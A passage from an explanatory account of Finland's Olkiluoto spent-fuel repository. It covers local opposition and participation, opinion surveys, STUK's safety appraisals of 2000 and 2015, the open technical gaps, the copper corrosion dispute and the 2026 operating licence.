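The Lovisa movement, in Loviisa, objected to underground disposal anywhere. Its representative, Thomas Rosenberg, called the assessment "long, frustrating, co-optative, and scientifically camouflaged" and said it served only to legitimise decisions. He presumably used "co-optative" to mean that critics who took part lent their names to a process they couldn't change. The movement still got an alternative method, Dry Rock Deposition, onto the agenda and made local people more aware of nuclear issues. Tensions between Finnish and Swedish speakers deepened the division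 in the town.

Greenpeace and the Finnish Association for Nature Conservation made similar arguments in Parliament, but their influence was limited there too. Verwaaijen (2019), a thesis based on 19 interviews in Finland and 6 in the Netherlands, attributes this partly to a schedule that the authorities had fixed in advance and to the dominance of technical experts, which left campaigners with little standing in discussions about the bedrock and copper canisters.

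### Who could check the company's evidence?

Opponents told the 2001 workshop that they couldn't afford independent experts. Finnish social scientists have made the same criticism on behalf of the candidate municipalities. Kojo calls these municipalities "mere objects of knowledge production and dissemination" and points out that they had no right to order studies or advice at the state's expense. In Sweden, candidate municipalities received money from the Nuclear Waste Fund for their own information work. The Finnish municipalities could name members of the group that steered social research in the public programme on nuclear waste, but had no such role in the technical research on safety.

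Under this arrangement, the municipalities could influence research on local attitudes but not research on the hazard. A council that wanted to know how copper would behave in Olkiluoto's groundwater, for example, could ask Posiva or STUK but had no specialist of its own to judge the answer.

Pekka Hokkanen argued that Posiva had a strong reason to use the assessment to win acceptance because it needed local councillors' votes, and that councillors became the main targets of its information and lobbying. At the workshop, he described public participation as negligible and said it had decreased as the process went on. He blamed unfamiliarity with such assessments, exhaustion, unequal resources and doubt that taking part would make any difference. Critics drew much of their evidence from social research in the waste programme. Tapio Litmanen, a sociologist at the University of Jyväskylä, explained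 that this research was added to the programme in the mid-1990s because of the municipal veto and the coming assessment.

Some public bodies shared parts of this criticism. Jorma Jantunen of a regional environment centre reported that the Ministry of the Environment was satisfied with the level of participation but objected to Posiva's advertising campaign. The Finnish Environment Institute thought the assessment was too focused on reaching a particular goal. It wanted more information about alternatives, and it wanted people from the whole country to take part, since the project affected everyone.

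Posiva and the authorities had several answers. Vira conceded that fewer people than expected had taken part, but said the debate was of high quality and the final report recorded dissenting views. Antti Leskinen, a consultant, thought the assessment was good by Finnish standards and warned against treating people who stay away from meetings as opponents. It would be equally wrong to count them as supporters. Eurajoki's eight comments could mean that residents were content, trusted the council, or thought writing to the ministry was pointless.

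The authorities answered that municipalities already had independent expert help. VTT's researchers stressed that the public research programme had run separately from Posiva's work since 1989. Tero Varjoranta of STUK, the regulator, said that residents wanted it to act as a referee and to take the municipality's side on health. STUK therefore visited municipalities when they asked and helped local journalists who lacked the resources to research the subject. Even Tuikka said that STUK had become more visible, which he welcomed.

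This is a reasonable answer to the charge that nobody except Posiva examined the evidence, but it doesn't address Kojo's complaint, because STUK and the research programme both worked for the state, which chose their questions. A municipality might have wanted to investigate something that the regulator considered settled. Kojo also notes that the municipalities were unwilling to spend their own money on such studies, though Loviisa had asked the state to pay.

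Most participants at the workshop thought that people had had enough chance to take part. Posiva, STUK, VTT and the ministry were its local hosts, and the company and public bodies supplied many of the Finnish speakers, so the majority view doesn't prove that people had enough chance. Some foreign participants suspected that they were still getting too rosy a picture. Claire Mays, an observer who studied the jokes, slips and vocabulary at the meeting, found a tendency to patronise outsiders such as protest groups and "ordinary people". The discussions still led to a recommendation that weaker groups receive resources to participate effectively.

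### Opinion after the choice of site

Surveys from 2007 and 2008 show what people thought of disposal at Olkiluoto several years after Parliament had approved it:

| Respondents | For | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurajoki, 2007 | 40% | 26% | 34% |
| Eurajoki, 2008 | 42% | 23% | 36% |
| Neighbouring municipalities, 2008 | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| Finland, 2007 | 42% | 37% | 21% |

The 2007 figures for Eurajoki come from a master's thesis by Johanna Aho, a project coordinator in Posiva's communications department, who sent questionnaires to 400 residents and received replies from 49%. The Universities of Tampere and Jyväskylä carried out the national survey. The 2008 figures come from Kari and colleagues, who sent 3,000 questionnaires to Eurajoki and its neighbours in June and received 606 replies. Only 20% responded, so people with strong views were probably overrepresented. The subject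 was also topical, because Posiva's plan for a larger repository was open for public viewing from 27 May to 25 July, according to Posiva's *Expansion of the Repository for Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2008).

Support was 59% in 1999 and about 40% in the later surveys, but the surveys are too different to show that it fell. The later questionnaires came by post and offered a neutral answer, which about a quarter of respondents chose. Opinion had hardly changed compared with Kurki's results from 1994. Kari and colleagues suggest that attitudes are long-lasting, and that neither the official decisions nor Posiva's years of research and publicity had much lasting effect on acceptance.

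Beliefs about safety are easier to track because the annual survey kept the same statement. In Eurajoki, the share who agreed that waste could be disposed of safely in the Finnish bedrock rose to 53% in 2003, while 23% disagreed. In 2004, 41% agreed and 43% disagreed. The cause of this change is uncertain. Posiva began excavating ONKALO that year, which may have made the project seem more real, but the survey's local sample also grew to 320. By 2008, 41% agreed and 34% disagreed. Nationally, agreement rose from 14% in 1983 to 31% in 2008, but 44% still disagreed.

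Many Finns supported disposal without believing it was safe. In a 2008 Eurobarometer survey, around eight in ten agreed that there was no safe way to get rid of high-level waste, yet 65% considered deep disposal the most appropriate long-term solution. People could hold both views if they regarded a repository as the least bad choice.

Opinion within the area also differed widely between groups. In the 2008 survey, 46% of men but only 26% of women agreed with disposal at Olkiluoto, as did 66% of people earning at least €60,000 a year. Kari and colleagues call this a "latent social cleavage", meaning a division that could turn into open conflict but had not. The council was again less divided than the public. Eurajoki's respondents split 42% to 39% on expanding the repository for TVO and Fortum, whereas the council approved an expansion for Fortum's planned reactor by 22 votes to 4 in August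 2009.

More recent research has examined why residents accept a repository. For *Perceptions of justice influencing community acceptance of spent nuclear fuel disposal* (2019), Vilhunen, Kojo and colleagues surveyed 454 residents of Eurajoki and Pyhäjoki, the two possible hosts of a second repository. They assume that host communities are the main victims of any injustice because they live with the potential radiation risk. Since the survey concerned a new repository, it offers little evidence of whether residents considered the decision of 2000 fair. Kari (2020), in a dissertation on Eurajoki, concludes that neither economic dependence nor familiarity with the industry is enough to explain acceptance. Residents also considered their relationship with the company and whether the project would contribute to the community's well-being.

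Residents most clearly opposed taking waste from other companies and countries. In 2008, 62% of survey respondents in Eurajoki opposed expanding the repository for other Finnish companies' fuel, and 89% opposed expanding it for imported fuel. The municipality took a similar position in 2026, when it asked Parliament for a say over any foreign waste while Posiva waited for its operating licence.

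## What had been shown about safety when consent was given?

When Eurajoki's council voted on 24 January 2000, the main evidence that a repository at Olkiluoto would stay safe was a set of calculations called TILA-99. STUK had reviewed them and found no safety reason to refuse a decision in principle. But it also wrote that Posiva had not yet demonstrated safety with the certainty that a construction licence would require, and described what the company still had to find out.

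### How TILA-99 tested the repository

VTT carried out the safety assessment for Posiva. *Safety assessment of spent fuel disposal in Hästholmen, Kivetty, Olkiluoto and Romuvaara* (Vieno and Nordman, 1999) covered all four candidate sites in 253 pages.

Vieno and Nordman calculated what would happen if particular things went wrong. In one scenario, a canister goes into the ground with a tiny hole in it. In another, the canister disappears, leaving the fuel exposed to clay and water. In others, the bentonite clay performs very badly, or gas drives radioactive substances out of the canister. They worked out how fast the substances would dissolve, travel through the clay and rock, and reach a shallow well that people drink from.

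The government's safety rules of March 1999 capped the radiation dose to the most exposed people at 0.1 millisieverts (mSv) a year for at least several thousand years. People usually receive a few mSv a year from natural sources.

Vieno and Nordman analysed one canister at a time and gave each input, such as the flow of groundwater, a single value. They tried to choose conservative values, meaning ones that would overstate the dose, so that the real dose should be under the limit if the calculated one was. STUK found it difficult to judge how conservative the overall result was, because some uncertainties were so wide that the analysts could not always choose a safely pessimistic value.

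Ruokola (2000), in *Posiva's application for a Decision in Principle concerning a disposal facility*, presents STUK's review in English. STUK grouped the radioactive substances by how easily they move, because the barriers work very differently for each group:

- Caesium-137 and strontium-90 decay so quickly that the canister, the clay and the rock can each hold them back until most of them are gone.
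- Plutonium and other heavy elements dominate the radioactivity after the first few hundred years. They hardly dissolve in the oxygen-free water at repository depth and they move slowly through clay and rock, so they should stay in place unless more than one barrier fails.
- Iodine-129, carbon-14, chlorine-36 and a few others dissolve easily, and neither clay nor rock delays them much. Between 1% and 12% of them would escape as soon as water entered a canister. But they never make up more than about a thousandth of the total radioactivity.

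Most of the doses in TILA-99 therefore come from the small, mobile group, and they change little if a single barrier works worse than expected. This is good evidence that the repository can tolerate one fault, but much weaker evidence that it can tolerate several at once, when the plutonium could begin to move.

### What STUK concluded

STUK compared Posiva's plans with the 1999 safety rules. It obtained statements from four Finnish research institutions, two reports on the canister from VTT's manufacturing specialists, and a joint opinion from ten foreign experts, who met at STUK in September 1999. VTT, one of the four Finnish institutions, had produced TILA-99, so the foreign group was the more independent check.

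STUK had few people of its own for this work. *Regulatory control of nuclear safety in Finland* (Tossavainen, 2001) reports that STUK's staff spent 2.0 person-years on nuclear waste regulation in all of 2000. The government's advisory committee on nuclear energy warned that STUK had fewer waste specialists than regulators in several other countries, according to the annexes to the government's decision published by the Finnish Parliament. Most of the checking came after consent was given. Since 2000, STUK and its outside experts have put more than 250 person-years into supervising and reviewing the project, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

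STUK formally found nothing to indicate that Posiva could not build a safe facility, which is all the law requires for a decision in principle. Elsewhere in the document, it went further. It wrote in the summary that the concept and the site had "good potential" to meet the long-term requirements, and in the chapter on long-term safety that they did meet them, provided that the barriers as a whole did not perform much worse than TILA-99 assumed. The government's claim in December 2000 that the method was safe according to current knowledge is close to the sentence in that chapter, but omits the condition. Posiva still had to show that the barriers would perform as assumed. STUK did not tell the ministry that the repository "can be built to be safe" until February 2015, as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator approves Posiva's waste repository plan*.

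The ten foreign experts called Posiva's concept "fundamentally sound" and supported a decision in principle, but they wanted the approval to oblige Posiva to do specific further research. They agreed that the canister and the bentonite together could contain the waste for at least hundreds of thousands of years if four things were true:

- the canisters had no defects to begin with
- the chemistry around them stayed stable
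- corrosive substances crossed the clay only by slow diffusion
- the nearby rock stayed mechanically stable

All four were still open to some degree in 1999. The group also found that the way Vieno and Nordman had chosen the scenarios in TILA-99 was behind the state of the art and would not be good enough for a construction licence. TILA-99 described convincingly how ice ages might change each site, but the scenarios it calculated had little connection with that description.

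STUK went beyond safety findings in its statement. It argued, as the government later did, that Finland would lose expertise if the project stalled, and it added that a delay would raise the cost.

### What Posiva still had to find out

The table sets out the main gaps that STUK and its reviewers identified.

| Subject | What Posiva had by 1999 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Making and welding the canister | A first full-size canister of copper and iron | A canister of the required quality; the metal's microstructure did not meet the specifications, and welding and inspection methods were still in development |
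| Corrosion and creep | A design in which copper would take up to millions of years to corrode through | Evidence on whether pitting, stress corrosion or creep (slow deformation under load) could break a canister early |
| Bentonite | Evidence that the clay is very stable and would tolerate water somewhat saltier than at the planned depth | Confirmation that it would withstand heat, gas and harmful minerals, and that the heavy canister would not sink through it |
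| Rock structure | A model of the site with about thirty fracture zones | Enough data on the direction of the zones, and on whether the rock was strong enough for the planned tunnels |
| Failures with a common cause | Scenarios that mostly dealt with one fault at a time | An analysis of how one fault could bring on another, or damage many canisters at once |

The canister was probably the most serious gap. The rules required the man-made barriers to keep practically everything in for several thousand years, but when Eurajoki's council voted for the repository, nobody had yet made a canister to the required standard. A disappointing prototype is normal in engineering, and the Finnish and Swedish companies were making quick progress with copper welding.

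The gap on common causes is easiest to see in TILA-99's pinhole scenario. Vieno and Nordman assumed that the hole stayed the same size, but one small defect could damage two barriers, the canister and the clay. Water that gets in would corrode the iron inside the canister. The corrosion products take up more space than the iron did, so they could widen the hole and press on the clay, while gas from the corrosion could force its way out through the clay.

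STUK used TILA-99's results to estimate the effect. A pinhole that never grows would give less than 0.000001 mSv a year per canister during the first 10,000 years. If the chain of damage happened within the first few thousand years, the dose would be 0.0001 to 0.001 mSv, at least a hundred times as much. At those doses, 100 to 1,000 canisters would have to fail in the same way at about the same time to reach the limit of 0.1 mSv. The 4,000 tU that the government approved in 2000 would fill roughly 2,000 canisters, judging by the number in the 2026 licence. A few defective canisters would therefore not matter much, but a manufacturing fault that affected a large share of them could. A more optimistic Swedish assessment from 1999 found that nothing would leave a canister with a pinhole for 200,000 years.

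When Eurajoki's council agreed to a repository for up to 9,000 tU of spent fuel, no one had shown that Olkiluoto could hold that much. Posiva had applied to build at a depth of 400 to 700 metres. STUK expected that the deepest part of this range might be unusable, because groundwater becomes saltier with depth and Posiva's own studies indicated that tunnels below 600 metres might need demanding reinforcement. A repository for 4,000 tU would occupy about one square kilometre on a single level, and a much larger one would extend beyond the area that Posiva had concentrated on. The foreign experts could not tell whether fuel from additional reactors would fit, and the advisory committee on nuclear safety said that this could become clear only at the construction licence stage.

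The foreign experts sorted the remaining work by urgency. Before Posiva chose a place for the shaft, they wanted it to explain how it would fit the tunnels between the fracture zones and cope with the stresses in the rock. They gave it until 2010 to improve its safety assessment. Other questions needed underground measurements, and the group thought Posiva could not learn much more from the surface.

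### A rock movement after the next ice age

The highest dose that STUK calculated for long-term safety is for a scenario with an earthquake. A thick ice sheet weighs down the ground, and when it melts, earthquakes can be much stronger and more frequent than they are in Finland today. A large movement along a fracture through the repository could break several canisters at once.

Vieno and Nordman assumed that canisters break 30,000 years from now, that the bentonite stops working, and that the flow and chemistry of the groundwater become unfavourable. With several barriers lost at once, plutonium-239 becomes the main source of the dose, which totals 0.03 mSv a year for each broken canister.

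STUK thought that one movement might break as many as several tens of canisters. It put the maximum dose at about 2 mSv a year, which corresponds to about 67 broken canisters and is twenty times the limit of 0.1 mSv. Even this scenario would not be a catastrophe, because the dose is no more than people commonly receive from nature.

The rules treat unlikely events differently from expected ones. The regulator multiplies the dose by the probability of the event and compares the result with the limit. For a dose of 2 mSv and a probability p, the scenario passes if:

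2 mSv × p < 0.1 mSv, so p < 0.05

The repository therefore meets the rule only if the probability of such a movement is below about 5%. STUK judged that it was, provided that Posiva puts the repository in an appropriate place. The English text calls the probability "small", while the Finnish original calls it very small (*hyvin pieneksi*). STUK concluded that the weighted dose would stay well below the limit, but in the same passage it called any numerical estimate of the probability "highly uncertain".

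These statements are compatible, because one in twenty is a fairly lenient requirement and a geologist may have good grounds for thinking the chance is far lower without knowing whether it is 1% or 0.01%. But the scenario passed on expert judgement, with no calculated probability. STUK had firmer figures for accidental drilling into a canister. That could give a worker a high dose, but at the current rate of deep drilling the chance is around one in ten million a year. The rules allow up to one in a million a year for doses above 500 mSv.

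The acceptable probability also depends on when the movement happens. Newer research suggested that the next ice age would come later than TILA-99 assumed. If the movement happened after more than 50,000 years, the dose would be about half as large, and a probability of up to 10% would be acceptable.

TILA-99 also assumed that escaping substances would be diluted in about ten times as much water as a Swedish assessment assumed, and the foreign experts did not accept this as conservative. STUK listed the difference among TILA-99's weaknesses but still used its dose for the rock movement without adjusting it. With a tenth of the water, that dose would be roughly ten times higher.

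| Assumption | Highest dose a year | The probability must be below |
|---|---|---|
| STUK's calculation | 2 mSv | 5% |
| Movement after more than 50,000 years | 1 mSv | 10% |
| A tenth of the dilution | 20 mSv | 0.5% |

It was also not yet certain that Posiva could meet STUK's condition about placing the repository appropriately. Posiva planned to keep the tunnels at least 50 metres from the major fracture zones, but the foreign experts objected that it had not clearly defined a fracture zone and so could not yet rely on avoiding them. They also rejected relying on today's dry fractures to stay dry, because an ice age could change how water flows through them.

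### What if every canister failed?

For the period after several thousand years, the rules replace the dose limit with limits on how much of each radioactive substance may reach the environment in a year. STUK tested these limits with a deliberately pessimistic example that assumed the canisters start to fail after 10,000 years and none works as a barrier after 50,000 years. It took the releases, in gigabecquerels (GBq, a billion radioactive decays per second), from TILA-99's disappearing-canister scenario.

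| Substance | Highest release a year | Limit | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon-14 | 0.5 GBq | 10 GBq | 5% |
| Chlorine-36 | 0.1 GBq | 1 GBq | 10% |
| Tin-126 | 0.3 GBq | 1 GBq | 30% |
| Iodine-129 | 0.01 GBq | 1 GBq | 1% |
| Caesium-135 | 0.04 GBq | 1 GBq | 4% |

Every release is below its limit, even though all the canisters fail long before the end of their design life. But the limits were provisional. STUK had used them in 1994 to review an earlier assessment, and it expected newer research to change them, though probably by no more than a factor of ten. If the limits for tin-126 and chlorine-36 both became ten times stricter, the tin-126 release would be three times its limit and the chlorine-36 release would be at its limit.

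In this example, the clay and the rock keep working, and the repository meets the dose limit even without any canisters. In the earthquake scenario, only some tens of canisters fail, but the clay and the favourable groundwater are lost too, and the dose is twenty times the limit before STUK weights it by probability. The number of canisters that fail matters less than whether the other barriers fail with them, which was the question TILA-99 had examined least.

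### Why Olkiluoto?

STUK found no crucial safety differences between the four candidate sites and nothing that made any of them obviously unsuitable. It noted that Posiva had based its choice mainly on factors other than geology. The foreign experts couldn't distinguish the sites by their geology either, except in how their groundwater chemistry would develop. They pointed out that the clay makes the canisters less sensitive to differences in the surrounding rock.

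Groundwater at repository depth seemed to flow a little more slowly at Olkiluoto than at the other three sites. But the rock was relatively weak and under high horizontal stress, the salty water might affect the clay, and the groundwater chemistry was the most complex of the four. The foreign experts thought Olkiluoto was "likely to be a workable site", but they did not call it the best.

The practical case for Olkiluoto was stronger. According to the Finnish Government, Posiva cited local consent, the fuel already on the island, and the fact that a repository there would keep transport to a minimum. The government added that the power plant already provided infrastructure and security for the site. The foreign experts also listed local acceptance as an advantage, and noted that fuel from Loviisa could be brought by sea.

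The finding that the sites were equally safe depends partly on how closely anyone had compared them. TILA-99 mostly used general rock data for all four sites, and STUK asked for more data specific to Olkiluoto in the next assessment. A more detailed study might have found differences that TILA-99 missed, but conditions varied so much within each site that it might not have produced a useful ranking.

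### Did safety set a minimum and consent make the choice?

These findings suggest that four sites met a minimum standard of safety and that consent decided which of them was chosen. If so, Finland gave up little or no safety by choosing a willing host. This would also answer the complaint that Posiva chose Olkiluoto for political reasons, since politics would have mattered only among sites that were safe enough.

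The account fits the last step of the search fairly well, but the standard was only that nobody had found a reason to rule a site out, so a site could meet it in 1999 and still prove unsuitable later. The advisory committee on nuclear safety said that Posiva would have to investigate other places if Olkiluoto's bedrock turned out to be unsafe. To reflect this, the Ministry of the Environment proposed that the government present the decision mainly as permission to continue research at Olkiluoto, and wait until the construction licence to examine thoroughly whether the solution was acceptable. The government instead declared that construction was in the overall interest of society.

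Loviisa also had a majority in favour, so consent alone did not decide the matter. The two municipalities differed in the amount of fuel and the room for a repository. The foreign experts questioned that comparison. They saw no clear geological reason for Posiva to rank Hästholmen second, and did not understand why it had considered only the rock under the island and not a wider area around it.

The account is less accurate for the search as a whole. STUK notes that local attitudes and land ownership were already important when TVO selected areas for fieldwork in the 1980s. TVO may have passed over places with good rock but unwilling residents or landowners before anyone assessed their safety. Consent therefore helped determine which sites were assessed for safety, as well as Posiva's choice among those that passed.

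Critics near Olkiluoto first disputed the safety argument. The neighbouring municipality of Eura thought that disposal in Finnish bedrock had not yet been studied enough. Lappi, another neighbour, said that the assessments relied too much on assumptions and that the application didn't explain what would happen if further research brought surprises. It concluded that a decision in principle was not justified. One Eurajoki resident wrote to the ministry that the local bedrock was unsuitable and at risk of earthquakes, and that the older rock of eastern Finland would be better.

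STUK's review partly answers the resident. Recorded earthquakes within 100 kilometres of Olkiluoto had been small and infrequent, and the candidate site in Kuhmo, in eastern Finland, had been found no safer. But these records are a poor guide to conditions after an ice age, when the danger would be greatest. Lappi's objection is harder to dismiss because STUK agreed that much of the evidence was missing. They disagreed about whether that evidence was needed before a decision in principle or only before construction, and STUK was right about what the law required.

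Other critics accepted that consent had decided the choice of site but questioned whose consent should count. Kiukainen, also a neighbouring municipality, found it questionable that the approval of a very small group of citizens had carried so much weight in a matter of the overall interest of society. Lappi wanted the opinion of the surrounding region to count, and another Eurajoki resident wanted everyone within 50 kilometres to have a vote. This is a serious objection if several sites are safe enough and consent is to decide between them, because the geological differences are then too small to justify letting one municipality decide for a region.

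### Did the appraisal come before the vote?

Eurajoki's council could rely on STUK's safety appraisal only if it was finished before the council voted, and it appears to have been. *Spent Fuel Disposal in Finland* (Paltemaa 2013), a presentation by a STUK official, gives the order as STUK's appraisal, municipal acceptance, government approval and Parliament's ratification. The English version of the appraisal is dated March 2000, two months after the council's vote, but it is a translation.

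Other dates fit this order. The last Finnish institution's statement to STUK is dated 1 November 1999, so STUK must have finished its appraisal after that. STUK's summary of its work in 1999 mentions its statement on the environmental impact assessment but not the appraisal. STUK therefore most likely delivered the Finnish original in January 2000, before the council met on the 24th, though the exact day is uncertain.

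The council could know that STUK supported the decision and that the evidence was incomplete, but it had little time to study the reasons. The appraisal was about forty pages long, with sixteen annexes by outside experts, and the foreign group had said that Posiva's safety documents were not very accessible to non-specialists. The group suggested that Posiva write a separate report for the public, who "need to be convinced of the arguments".

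Residents had even less information when they wrote to the ministry in the summer and autumn of 1999 and spoke at the hearing that November. Those who called the research insufficient did not have STUK's account of the gaps, which would have supported them on several points.

The appraisal also came late for the council's leaders, who had supported a repository for more than a year. When the foreign experts met in September 1999, they already noted that Eurajoki "has indicated that it is willing to accept a repository". The council's vote in January was the same as its vote on the Vuojoki agreement in May, so there is no sign that STUK's findings changed the result. The findings mattered more as a safeguard, because a serious obstacle would have stopped the project however willing Eurajoki was.

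## What happened after consent, and could the project still be stopped?

After Parliament's vote in May 2001, Posiva took 25 years to obtain its construction and operating licences. In that time it closed or narrowed several of the gaps that STUK had listed in 2000. It also dug into the site and spent its owners' money, so refusing a licence became more expensive as the evidence improved.

### Research tunnels that became the repository

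In 2001 Parliament's Environment Committee asked for a thorough and public review of the undisturbed bedrock before any digging. The documents that Posiva sent STUK in 2003 for authorising ONKALO, the underground research facility, dealt with the technical side of that request. According to three STUK officials, the documents covered the layout, the natural state of the site, the disturbance that digging would cause and a monitoring programme (Heinonen, Paltemaa and Hämäläinen, 2014, *Regulatory Review and Assessment of the 2012 Construction License Application*).

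Excavation began in 2004. Posiva planned ONKALO as part of the future repository, and STUK (2015) notes in its statement on the construction licence that it supervised the digging under the same procedures as for a nuclear facility. Because the repository would reuse ONKALO's access tunnel, Posiva didn't have to dig a second one, and it could take measurements in the rock that would surround the fuel. But this also meant that Posiva started building part of the repository eleven years before it had a construction licence, an arrangement that Greenpeace had opposed in 2001.

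Nothing found in the tunnels counted seriously against Olkiluoto. In 1999 the foreign experts had thought it had the most complex groundwater chemistry of the four sites. By 2015 STUK considered the work on that chemistry among Posiva's most solid evidence, although nobody had yet explained why the water in the rock's pores differed from the water in its fractures. Posiva also chose a depth of 400 to 450 metres, which avoided the deeper levels that STUK had doubted.

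STUK read drafts of the safety case throughout these years. The ministry made Posiva submit a draft licence application by the end of 2009, and STUK used it to rehearse its formal review. At first STUK worked from a list of safety concerns. According to Heinonen and colleagues, addressing them one at a time often added little to the overall assessment, so STUK wrote a review plan that followed the legal requirements instead. Reading drafts exposed problems early, but by commenting for eleven years STUK also helped shape the safety case it would judge. It reduced this risk by hiring outside experts to run independent models.

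### What STUK asked for in 2015

Posiva applied for the construction licence on 28 December 2012 with a new safety case, TURVA-2012. The review was much larger than the appraisal of 2000. Between 60 and 70 experts supported it during 2013, contributing about 13 person-years of work. In 2000, STUK's own staff had spent 2.0 person-years on all nuclear waste regulation.

STUK now had to apply the stricter legal test for a construction licence, and it also inspected Posiva's management, safety culture and suppliers. In February 2015 it gave a favourable statement. The table shows how much progress Posiva had made on the main gaps from 2000.

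| Gap in 2000 | What Posiva had by 2015 | What STUK still wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Making and welding the canister | Components that met the preliminary quality requirements, and a chosen welding method | Approved methods for manufacture and inspection |
| Corrosion and creep | An analysis good enough for construction | More evidence on how copper resists corrosion and mechanical load |
| Bentonite | Test blocks, but no full-size buffer blocks made by the planned method | Evidence that the clay stays stable and swells as intended |
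| Rock structure | Tunnels at repository depth and a system for classifying rock | Proof that the system works in the first disposal tunnels |
| Failures with a common cause | More scenarios, including rock movements that also erode the clay | A more systematic choice of scenarios in which barriers fall short |

Posiva had gone furthest with canister manufacture and knowledge of the rock. The other three gaps were smaller than in 2000 but still open.

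In Posiva's base scenario, one canister has a manufacturing defect and everything else works. The calculated releases after 10,000 years are about 10,000 times below STUK's limits, or about 1,000 times below if the barriers perform worse than planned. STUK commissioned independent calculations of the same cases, which gave similar results.

Such margins give little information about a failure that Posiva left out, and STUK's main criticism was of how Posiva chose its scenarios. The foreign experts had warned in 1999 that the method behind TILA-99 would not be good enough for a construction licence. STUK accepted the improved method for construction but wrote that it did not show systematic preparation for every development that could affect safety. Most of the performance targets for the barriers also lacked a measurable criterion. In a companion review of the safety case, STUK (2015) asked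 for clearer arguments and less uncertainty about the barriers.

Posiva's treatment of earthquakes had improved. Posiva calculated a dose of about 3 mSv a year if a rock movement broke one canister 200 years after closure. That is a hundred times the dose per canister in TILA-99, probably in large part because TILA-99 assumed the movement would happen 30,000 years from now, when the fuel will be much less radioactive. If the dose is weighted by probability, as it was in 2000, the event meets the dose limit if its probability is below about 3%, or about 0.3% if ten canisters break at once.

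In 2000 STUK had relied on expert judgement for the probability of an earthquake breaking a canister. Posiva now had a probabilistic analysis. It varied the time of the rock movement, and the expected dose stayed below the limit. STUK considered the risk very low but wanted fuller calculations, including calculations of how a fault might spread into neighbouring fractures.

STUK tied its demands to particular stages of the work:

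- Before digging the disposal tunnels, Posiva had to show that it could install the canisters, clay and filling accurately enough.
- In the first disposal tunnels, it had to prove that its classification system reliably picked out suitable rock.
- By the operating licence application, it had to improve the evidence on copper and clay, define its performance targets and include the low-level waste on the same site in the safety case.

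STUK could delay one stage without rejecting the whole project. This was a practical way to regulate the first facility of its kind, but it also allowed Posiva to build while important parts of the safety case were unfinished.

On 12 November 2015 the government granted a construction licence for 6,500 tonnes of uranium. Posiva had applied for 9,000, which included fuel from the abandoned fourth Olkiluoto reactor. The government's press release, reposted by Kearney (2015) as *Posiva receives a construction licence for a spent nuclear fuel disposal facility*, lists further analyses that Posiva had to supply with its next application, including analyses of the environmental effects and the retrievability of the fuel.

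Parliament requested a safety report in 2001 but heard it only one day before the government granted the licence, so members had almost no chance to influence the decision.

### The dispute over copper

According to standard chemistry, copper hardly reacts with pure, oxygen-free water, because the reaction stops after producing a trace of hydrogen. The water around the canisters should lose its oxygen fairly soon after closure. The main remaining threat would then be sulphide in the groundwater, which the clay slows down. Gunnar Hultquist, Peter Szakálos and other researchers in Stockholm challenged the standard view of copper. In their experiments, copper in oxygen-free water kept giving off hydrogen, which they took as evidence that the copper was still corroding.

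The copper shell is about 5 centimetres thick, so even slow corrosion would matter over the life of a repository:

5 cm ÷ 100,000 years = 0.5 micrometres a year

If copper corroded evenly at a higher rate than this, the shell would not last 100,000 years. SKB, the Swedish waste company that developed the disposal method with Posiva, rejected the critics' conclusion. According to OKDiario, a Spanish news site, an SKB report found no reason to expect corrosion to exceed the established predictions by enough to affect safety. SKB had an obvious interest in that answer. Chemists at Uppsala University also repeated the experiment and found no continuing corrosion, though they did so for SKB.

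In 2015 STUK accepted Posiva's analysis for construction, but it named the corrosion resistance and mechanical durability of copper among the deficiencies that Posiva had to investigate before applying to operate. In August 2026 it concluded that the facility as a whole met the requirements. STUK must therefore have found the remaining uncertainty about copper acceptable, but that does not amount to finding that the critics were wrong.

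The dispute also matters less for radiation doses than for the life of the canister. Even at 1 to 5 micrometres a year, corrosion would take 10,000 to 50,000 years to get through the copper. In STUK's pessimistic example from 2000, canisters failed over that same period, but releases stayed within the limits. Early corrosion would be much more serious if the clay also failed.

### The operating licence

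Posiva applied for the operating licence on 30 December 2021, and STUK began its review in May 2022. The ministry wanted STUK's opinion by the end of 2023. It moved the deadline first to the end of 2024, then to the end of 2025 and finally to June 2026. STUK delivered its opinion on 4 August 2026.

Part of the delay came from the paperwork, which the regulator, STUK, described as deficient and inconsistent in a press release, *Statement on the operating licence for a nuclear waste final disposal facility* (2025). Posiva was also still changing the technical systems, and STUK had to check how even small changes affected long-term safety.

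One of the last obstacles arose because Posiva had replaced the clay in its original plans with another. STUK was still waiting for proof of how the new clay would perform when the ministry extended the deadline to June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Further delay in Finnish repository licence review*. STUK had also found uncertainties in the safety case whose long-term effects still needed analysis. The stability of bentonite had been one of the more reassuring parts of the evidence in 2000, but results for one clay do not automatically apply to another, so the change partly reopened a question that had seemed nearly settled.

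STUK could now also examine a finished facility and the people who would run it. Posiva started a trial run without fuel in August 2024. World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator on track for repository decision by year-end* reports that months later STUK had still not received most of the test reports for systems important to safety. STUK put the company's organisation under enhanced supervision in autumn 2024. In January 2025 it said that schedule pressure might lead Posiva to press ahead before it had fully taken plans or nuclear requirements into account. Posiva's chief executive, Ilkka Poikolainen, welcomed the extra supervision.

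This is the clearest sign that the project's momentum had itself become a safety concern. It also shows that the regulator, STUK, was willing to make Posiva wait. STUK gave its opinion more than two and a half years after the original deadline, even though Posiva had nearly finished the facility and had a public target for opening it.

In August 2026 STUK found no obstacle to the licence but proposed conditions. According to World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026), Posiva should carry out its first periodic safety assessment early, update the long-term safety case and add to some of its plans. Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026) adds that the update should come once the disposal system is in operation. STUK's project manager, Antti Tynkkynen, explained that operation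 would give the first practical experience of how the plans and systems work.

The government granted the licence on 22 October 2026, for up to 6,500 tU and until the end of 2070, but Posiva may not start before STUK's inspection. According to World Nuclear News, Posiva must also give STUK a periodic safety assessment and an updated long-term safety case within ten years, and it must preserve the essential records for the state to use after closure.

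The licence also lets Posiva bury up to 1,500 cubic metres of low- and intermediate-level waste, and limited amounts of other Finnish waste, including some from hospitals and research institutes. The licence keeps foreign waste out, as Eurajoki's council demanded in January 2000, but the council's condition mentioned only spent fuel.

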